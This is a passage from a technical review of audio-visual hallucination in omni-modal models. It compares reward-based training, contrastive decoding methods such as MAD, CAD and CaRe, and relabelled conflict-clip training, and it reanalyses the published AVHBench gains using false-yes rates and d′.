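Xu also applied the penalty of 1 for 50 steps at different points in the run. The visual-hacking score fell to 0.60 when the penalty started before the rise, but stayed at about 0.78–0.88 when the penalty started after it. These runs used one model and one kind of penalty, so the exact steps won't apply to other models.

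### Judge rewards that favour the picture

A judge model can score the description as well as the answer, but this can introduce another bias. Ma and Lin tried six variants of GRPO on versions of Qwen2.5-Omni that had already undergone supervised training. All six ran for 1,000 steps and rewarded correct answers and formatting, and four added a reward from a judge. The table shows how training changed the effects of the picture and the sound on answers to questions about sound. It also gives the Shortcut Index, which should be zero for such questions.

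| Addition to the answer and format rewards | Effects of picture and sound | Change in index |
|---|---|---|
| A judge grades the model's description of the input | Picture up, sound unchanged | +0.019 |
| A judge answers from the description alone, and the reward is the improvement over its answer without it | Both up | −0.002 |
| The same kind of judge, with a reward that combines its correctness with the model's | Both up | +0.005 |
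| A judge with access to the picture or sound decides whether the description is accurate and sufficient | Inconclusive | – |
| No addition | Both up, picture about twice as much | +0.003 |
| No judge, but some training clips combine one video's picture with another's sound | – | −0.021 |

None of the variants removed the shortcut. The largest decrease, 0.021, came in a run that started at an index of about 0.55, so the picture still accounted for more than half of the total effect. Supervised training on the same kind of clips produced a decrease more than ten times as large. The three judge rewards that Ma and Lin tested on all 65 questions slightly increased the picture's effect, but only the first clearly raised the index. The fourth had results for only 31 questions.

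The judge used for the first variant scored the visual and audio parts of a description separately. The two scores had equal weight in the reward, but the judge awarded the visual score about three times as often. Suppose 30% of descriptions received the visual score and 10% received the audio score. Two random descriptions would then differ in their visual score 42% of the time and in their audio score 18% of the time. GRPO learns from such differences, so the model would get more feedback on describing the picture, despite the equal weights. A developer has to check how often the judge awards each score and whether those awards agree with human labels.

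A judge that reads only the description can reward a model that never used the soundtrack, because in an ordinary clip a good description of the picture is enough. For example, if the description mentions a woman playing a cello, the judge can correctly answer that a cello is audible.

### Rewards that no answer can earn

Ma and Lin also designed a reward to check directly which input the model had used. For a question about sound, the preferred answer had to change when they swapped the sound and stay the same when they swapped the picture. Before training, they tested this reward on four written responses to each of 179 questions, and none of the 716 responses earned it.

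The problem was that the written response stayed the same and only the clip changed. If the model has already written "I hear a cello", its next words depend mostly on that sentence. Replacing the cello in the clip with a trumpet hardly affects them, so the preferred answer stays the same. Every response in a group would then get a reward of zero, and the model would learn nothing from GRPO.

Having the model write a new answer for each version of the clip avoids this problem. Xu's penalty does this, so it could influence training, but generating the extra answers takes more computation. The reward must also vary among the answers the model produces.

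*ViSurf* (2025) shows the same difficulty with false premises. The model had to mark an object in a picture or return an empty list if the object wasn't there, and about 200 of the 7,200 training examples lacked the object. Ordinary reinforcement learning left accuracy on these cases at zero, except in rare runs where the model happened to give a few correct empty answers early on and accuracy reached 49.3%. Supervised training before reinforcement learning gave 38.1% without depending on this luck.

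A model that never declines to answer can also learn to keep guessing. In a face-recognition task in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), training with GRPO alone led to severe hallucinations. The model repeatedly named a person, retracted the name and started again, because its reward gave it no way to abstain. The remedy was supervised training on appropriate refusals.

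### Warning signs during training

Developers can detect some problems before training starts. Ye and colleagues had the untrained model answer each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it. If the success rates are the same, a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the image. If the model is always right or always wrong with the image, the rewards will rarely differ in a way that GRPO can use. For an omni-modal model, a developer should remove only the modality that the question is meant to test, since a question about sound may be easy to answer from the picture.

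Another baseline is a short training run without the designated modality. If this run produces most of the same improvement, the model is mainly learning something other than perception from the questions.

During training, the following measurements can reveal problems that the reward hides. A developer should take them on a fixed set of clips outside the training data.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely problem |
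|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without the designated modality | Both rise by similar amounts | The model is learning to answer from the text or another input |
| Answers to original and altered clips | More answers stay the same when they should change | The model is ignoring the altered input |
| Separate effects of picture and sound | The picture's effect on questions about sound grows | The reward favours the picture |
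| Questions the model answered correctly before training | It now gets many of them wrong | Training is weakening an existing skill |
| False claims in early and late parts of long answers | They increase towards the end | The model is relying on its own text |
| Judge scores for each modality | One modality earns points far more often | The judge is biased |
| Rewards within each group of answers | They are nearly always equal | The model has nothing to learn from, or has learned to give one safe answer |

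The checks should start early and be frequent at first, because the change in Xu's model took only about a dozen steps. Attention weights are a less useful warning sign, because attention can fall without harming the answer.

The reward is also a poor guide to when to stop training. In the coordinate-plot experiment, the average reward exceeded 0.97 by step 13, but the model kept getting better at finding the right point until step 75. In the long Geometry3K runs, the benchmark score stayed high while the model's ability to find named points declined. A developer should therefore choose the version of the model that does best on held-out tests of grounding and hallucination, even if another version earns a higher reward.

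## Comparing remedies and checking the result

Reward-based training changes a model's weights once, and the corrected model then runs as before. Developers can instead leave the weights alone and adjust the model's scores each time it answers, or train the model without any reward on conflict clips labelled with the right answers. Papers on all three approaches report higher accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound. But the gains are hard to compare, and the same gain can come from inventing fewer sounds or from missing fewer real ones.

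### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time with a damaged input. It then adjusts the raw scores that the softmax turns into token probabilities:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the intact input − α × score with the damaged input

The strength α is a positive number. A token that scores the same in both runs keeps its score, while a token that scores lower with the damaged input gets a higher score.

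Suppose the question about the street clip is "Is the dog making a sound?" With both inputs intact, "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5, so the model wrongly outputs "yes". With a damaged soundtrack, "yes" still scores 2.0 but "no" falls to 0.5. If α is 1, the adjusted scores are 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 for "yes" and 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 for "no", so the model outputs "no", the correct answer.

Damaging the picture would have the opposite effect. Without a clear view of the dog, "yes" might score only 0.5 while "no" stays at 1.5. The adjusted scores would then be 3.5 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", so the model would be more likely to report the invented bark.

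*MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of contrastive decoding that compares the intact clip with all its damaged versions and gives each the same weight. This lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound from 73.0% to 70.3%, while audio-visual contrastive decoding (AVCD) raised it to 75.8%. AVCD uses attention weights to select which inputs to damage, but it doesn't account for which input the question is about.

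### Letting the question set the weights

Chung and colleagues propose modality-adaptive decoding (MAD), which prompts the model to classify a question as needing audio, video or both. MAD turns the scores of these three answers into weights r_A, r_V and r_AV, which add up to one. For every token, it then combines four runs of the model. *CAD* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies MAD's formula to a weighted sum. The table gives the weights in this sum, with an example in which r_A is 0.8, r_V and r_AV are each 0.1, and the strength γ is 2.5.

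| Run | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 2 + 2γr_AV | 2.50 |
| Sound alone | 1 + γ(r_A − r_AV) | 2.75 |
| Picture alone | 1 + γ(r_V − r_AV) | 1.00 |
| Question alone | −γ(r_A + r_V) | −2.25 |

The negative weight in the last row reduces the influence of the language prior. The picture alone keeps a weight of 1 even when the model is certain that the question concerns only sound, so MAD weakens the picture's influence without removing it.

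MAD raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on questions about sound to 78.7%. Adjusting the weights to the model's estimate of what the question needs accounts for only part of such gains. With VideoLLaMA2-AV, equal weights for the three options raised accuracy on CMM from 73.5% to 79.4%, and the adaptive weights raised it further to 81.3%.

Deng and colleagues add a check for harmful conflicts. On CMM, they found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was wrong when given both inputs together in 4.5% of cases where it was right with each input alone. But it was right with both together in 8.7% of cases where it was wrong with each alone, so a combined answer that differs from the single-input answers isn't always an error.

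Their conflict-aware decoding (CAD) computes two numbers. The first measures how much the predictions from the sound, the picture and both together differ. The second measures how strongly the single-input answers contradict the combined one, giving more weight to decisive answers from a relevant input. If the first number is large enough, CAD multiplies the two and moves a corresponding amount of weight from the combined run to the single-input runs. This step raised accuracy on the questions about sound from 78.7% to 83.2%.

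CAD shrinks the first number when the question needs only one input. In the example above, it would multiply that number by about 0.36. The correction is therefore weakest for questions that are clearly about sound alone, even though it is clearest for these questions which input the answer should depend on.

### Moving the model's internal vector

CaRe, a method from Mi and colleagues, shifts the final prompt vector towards the designated modality. It does so only if the full clip and that modality alone lead to different answers, and it shifts the vector further when the answer from that modality alone is more decisive. To find the designated modality, CaRe asks the model to choose it from the question, without showing it the clip. With the standard prompt, the model chose correctly at least 99.5% of the time.

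Simply switching to the answer from the sound alone works less well than CaRe. Mi and colleagues tested this on the AVHBench questions about sound for which the sound-only answer differed from the original. The sound-only answer was right in 54.2% of these cases for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 48.6% for MiniCPM-o 2.6, while CaRe reached 63.1% and 59.4%. Since one of two opposite yes-or-no answers must be right, switching was hardly better than keeping the original answer for the first model and slightly worse for the second. Moving the vector part of the way, as CaRe does, probably changes the answer mainly where the evidence from the sound is strong.

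### Running cost and limits

MAD and CAD run the model four times for every token they generate, plus once per question to set the weights. A long description therefore takes roughly four times the usual computation. CaRe does its extra runs before the first token: a short text-only run, a run with one input and, if the answers differ, another run with both inputs. Generation then takes the usual amount of computation.

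Training takes more compute at the start but adds none afterwards. MoD-DPO++, the preference method of Chaubey and colleagues, took 1.8 hours on eight H100 processors. If a model answers many questions, training it soon takes less total compute than running it four times per token.

CAD and CaRe also need a fixed list of possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", so neither can yet correct a free description. MAD can, but Chung and colleagues measured its effect on hallucination only with benchmark questions. Sun and colleagues' PACD is a similar decoding method. All these methods need access to a model's scores or internal vectors, which commercial services often don't provide.

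Chaubey and colleagues compared AVCD, a decoding method that needs no training, with preference training on the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni. Average accuracy across AVHBench's three yes-or-no tasks was 75.6% with AVCD, 74.5% with plain DPO, 75.9% with OmniDPO and 80.4% with MoD-DPO++. AVCD therefore did about as well as DPO and OmniDPO, but worse than MoD-DPO++. The researchers did not test MAD, CAD or CaRe.

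### Training on relabelled conflict clips

Ma and Lin's DMC-Repair trains a model on the combinations of two pictures and two soundtracks from their factorial test. The correct answer for each combination is the one that the designated modality supports. For example, the answer to "Is there a cello sound?" is "yes" whenever the cello is on the soundtrack, whatever the picture shows.

Each picture then appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so the model can't predict the answer from the picture. It also can't predict the answer by checking whether the picture and sound match, because the matching clips and the conflicting clips each include one "yes" and one "no". For a question about the picture, the labels follow the picture instead, so the model has to use the question to decide which input matters. If a question needs both inputs, only the two original clips stay in the training set.

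The loss for each clip is

max(0, τ − [score of the correct answer − score of the other answer]),

where each score is the answer's average log-probability per token and τ is 1. The table applies it to the margins from the earlier cello example.

| Clip | Margin for "yes" | Correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cello picture, cello sound | 3 | yes | 0 |
| Cello picture, trumpet sound | 1 | no | 2 |
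| Trumpet picture, cello sound | −1 | yes | 2 |
| Trumpet picture, trumpet sound | −3 | no | 0 |

The model already answers the ordinary clips correctly, so it learns only from the conflict clips. This training needs no judge model, reward or sampled answers. Ma and Lin built 6,176 training clips from MUSIC-AVQA, and training took about three hours on four processors.

#### What the repair changed

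On 128 held-out questions about sound, the Shortcut Index fell by 59.9%, from 0.56 to 0.22. The model answered from the sound on 56.5% of conflict clips, up from 42.8%, but still failed to do so on more than four in ten.

Measuring the effects of picture and sound separately confirms that the repair reduced the picture's influence. On everyday clips from AVQA, which Ma and Lin didn't use for training, the picture's effect fell from 0.85 to 0.32 while the sound's effect stayed at about 1.5. Accuracy on ordinary AVQA clips rose from 68.3% to 82.2%.

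Ma and Lin also trained versions on different clips or labels, updating only a small set of added parameters. The table shows, in percent, how these versions answered 510 held-out conflict clips.

| Training clips | Followed the sound | Followed the picture | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 56.6 | 0.6 |
| All combinations | 61.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 |
| Only one of the two conflict clips per pair | 45.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 |
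| Conflict clips labelled as mismatched | 33.6 | 29.9 | 36.5 |
| One input removed instead of swapped | 43.8 | 41.6 | 14.6 |

Many of the unclear answers were just badly formatted. Without them, the version trained on the full set of combinations still led, with 67.0% against 51–55% for the other trained versions. The mismatch labels resemble some of the training examples that Wen and colleagues used. The labels can teach a model to report that picture and sound disagree, but not which one to base its answer on.

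#### Reinforcement learning after the repair

On AVHBench, the repair raised accuracy on questions about sound from 61.9% to 67.7%. Ma and Lin then ran 8,274 steps of GRPO with rewards for correct answers and formatting, which raised it to 73.2%. They don't report AVHBench results for the same GRPO run without the repair, so we don't know how much the repair contributed to the final accuracy.

Rewards of this kind had not removed the shortcut, but they didn't undo the repair either. The index on the held-out questions was the same before and after GRPO. But on AVQA, the picture's effect grew again, from 0.32 to 0.47. The index doesn't show most of this change, rising only from 0.22 to 0.24, because the sound's effect grew almost in proportion.

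The repair also had little effect on how the model describes sound. Its answers include a field for this description, but on AVHBench the model still left it empty more than four times in five, both after the repair and after GRPO.

### Why published gains cannot be ranked

Three papers tested AVCD and MAD on the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and the same AVHBench questions about sound. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

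| Tested by | Unmodified | AVCD | MAD | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 73.0 | 75.8 | 78.7 | – |
| Deng and colleagues | 75.7 | 75.6 | 79.4 | CAD: 83.2 |
| Mi and colleagues | 67.6 | 77.9 | 79.0 | CaRe: 80.9 |

AVCD gained 2.8 points in the first test, lost 0.1 in the second and gained 10.3 in the third. MAD gained 5.7, 3.7 and 11.4 points, but its final accuracy was almost the same each time, so its gain depended mainly on how low the unmodified model had scored. CAD gained less than CaRe (7.5 points against 13.3) but reached a higher accuracy, because its unmodified model had scored higher.

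Chaubey and colleagues report 77.4% for the unmodified model, higher than any of these scores. Ma and Lin started from a lower score, 61.9%, because they had already trained the model further. Even after the repair and GRPO, their version scored below the 77.4% that Chaubey and colleagues report for the unmodified model.

The papers differ in their prompts, the number of video frames and how they read the answers. For example, Mi and colleagues compare the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next token, while Ma and Lin have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Any of these differences could change how readily the model says "yes".

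### Fewer inventions or fewer misses

Accuracy can't reveal such a change, so it is better to compare the false-yes rate with the share of missed sounds. Readers can calculate both from the published results because Kim and colleagues balanced the questions about sound, with 1,145 for each answer.

Chaubey and colleagues define precision and recall differently from usual. Under their definitions, the scores for MoD-DPO++ show that the model reported a sound for about 460 of the 1,145 silent objects (40%) before training and 309 (27%) afterwards, while missed detections rose from 5% to 6%. Applying the usual definitions to the same scores would wrongly suggest that the model became more accurate by detecting more real sounds rather than by inventing fewer.

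A model can also reduce its false-yes rate just by saying "yes" less often. Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, that separates this from a better ability to tell real sounds from absent ones:

d′ = z(share of real sounds accepted) − z(false-yes rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the model can't tell present sounds from absent ones. The measure assumes that the model's evidence for present and absent sounds follows two normal curves of equal width. If so, a change in the model's tendency to answer "yes" doesn't affect d′.

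The false-yes rates, missed sounds and d′ values in the next table are calculated from the published accuracies and related scores. None of the papers reports them in this form.

| Test and version | Accuracy | False-yes rate | Missed sounds | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaubey and colleagues: unmodified | 77.4% | 40% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Plain DPO | 79.7% | 34% | 6% | 1.9 |
| OmniDPO | 80.8% | 25% | 14% | 1.8 |
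| MoD-DPO++ | 83.4% | 27% | 6% | 2.2 |
| Mi and colleagues: unmodified | 67.6% | 64% | 1% | 1.9 |
| MAD | 79.0% | 38% | 4% | 2.1 |
| CaRe | 80.9% | 33% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Ma and Lin: starting version | 61.9% | 25% | 51% | 0.6 |
| DMC-Repair | 67.7% | 26% | 38% | 0.9 |
| DMC-Repair, then GRPO | 73.2% | 29% | 25% | 1.2 |

The unmodified model has the same d′ in both tests, although its accuracy differs by almost 10 points. It seems to have distinguished real from absent sounds equally well in both tests but to have answered "yes" more readily in one of them. That difference alone may explain much of the disagreement between these baselines.

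OmniDPO had the lowest false-yes rate of the preference methods, but it missed almost three times as many sounds as the unmodified model, and its d′ didn't improve. Its higher accuracy seems to come from answering "yes" less often. MoD-DPO++ reduced false-yes answers almost as much and missed far fewer sounds.

The CMM results support this difference. OmniDPO raised the share of correct rejections by 2.2 points in the visual-dominance group and 0.1 points over all six groups, while MoD-DPO++ raised it by 7.4 and 2.6 points. MoD-DPO++ therefore reduced false reports on both benchmarks, though by much less on CMM as a whole.

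MAD and CaRe also made Qwen2.5-Omni less likely to answer "yes", and they increased d′ modestly. The result was different for MiniCPM-o 2.6, where the same calculation shows that CaRe reduced missed sounds from 21% to 9% but false "yes" answers only from 33% to 28%.

DMC-Repair produced the opposite pattern. Its d′ rose clearly, and after GRPO the model missed half as many sounds as at the start but invented slightly more. Ma and Lin attribute most of the gain to sounds that the starting version had missed. The 11.3-point improvement on a hallucination benchmark therefore mostly reflects better detection of real sounds, and a developer mainly concerned about invented sounds would need a further remedy.

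These figures also suggest a simple baseline. If the assumption behind d′ holds, the unmodified model could reach about 83% accuracy with the best threshold for saying "yes". A developer could use separate clips to choose how far the score for "yes" must exceed the score for "no". This would match or exceed most of the accuracies in the table without training or extra runs. The estimate needs to be tested, and the threshold would not improve free-form descriptions, but a method that requires more computation should be able to beat this baseline.

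### A checklist for a corrected model

The order of these checks puts the cheapest and most basic ones first.

1. Run the unmodified model again. Use the same prompt, frames and method of reading answers as for the corrected model, and compare only these two results. A baseline from another paper can differ by 10 points.

2. Count false "yes" answers and missed detections separately. If one falls while the other rises, calculate d′ or compare the result with a simple change of threshold.

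3. Test on conflict clips. Report how often the model follows the designated modality, and give the separate effects of picture and sound along with the Shortcut Index. Include questions about the picture, since a model that always follows the sound would otherwise appear perfect.

4. Use a dataset that played no part in training or in the choice of settings. Chung and colleagues chose MAD's strength using 100 examples from each dataset, which may favour their method slightly. Ma and Lin fixed their criteria for AVQA before they tested the repaired model on it.

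5. Check general ability, especially on questions that need both inputs. CaRe changed accuracy on Daily-Omni by half a point or less, so it did no visible harm there. A remedy that teaches a model to ignore one input could do well on hallucination tests and still fail this check.

6. Ask for full descriptions and record their length. Count the real sounds and objects they mention as well as the invented ones. Yes-or-no scores can't reveal missing detail, as the empty sound descriptions after DMC-Repair illustrate.

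7. Count refusals and unclear answers as a category of their own. In Ma and Lin's version with mismatch labels, they made up more than a third of the answers to conflict clips. The test should include clips without the necessary input, for which "I can't tell" is correct, and clips with clear evidence, for which it is an error.
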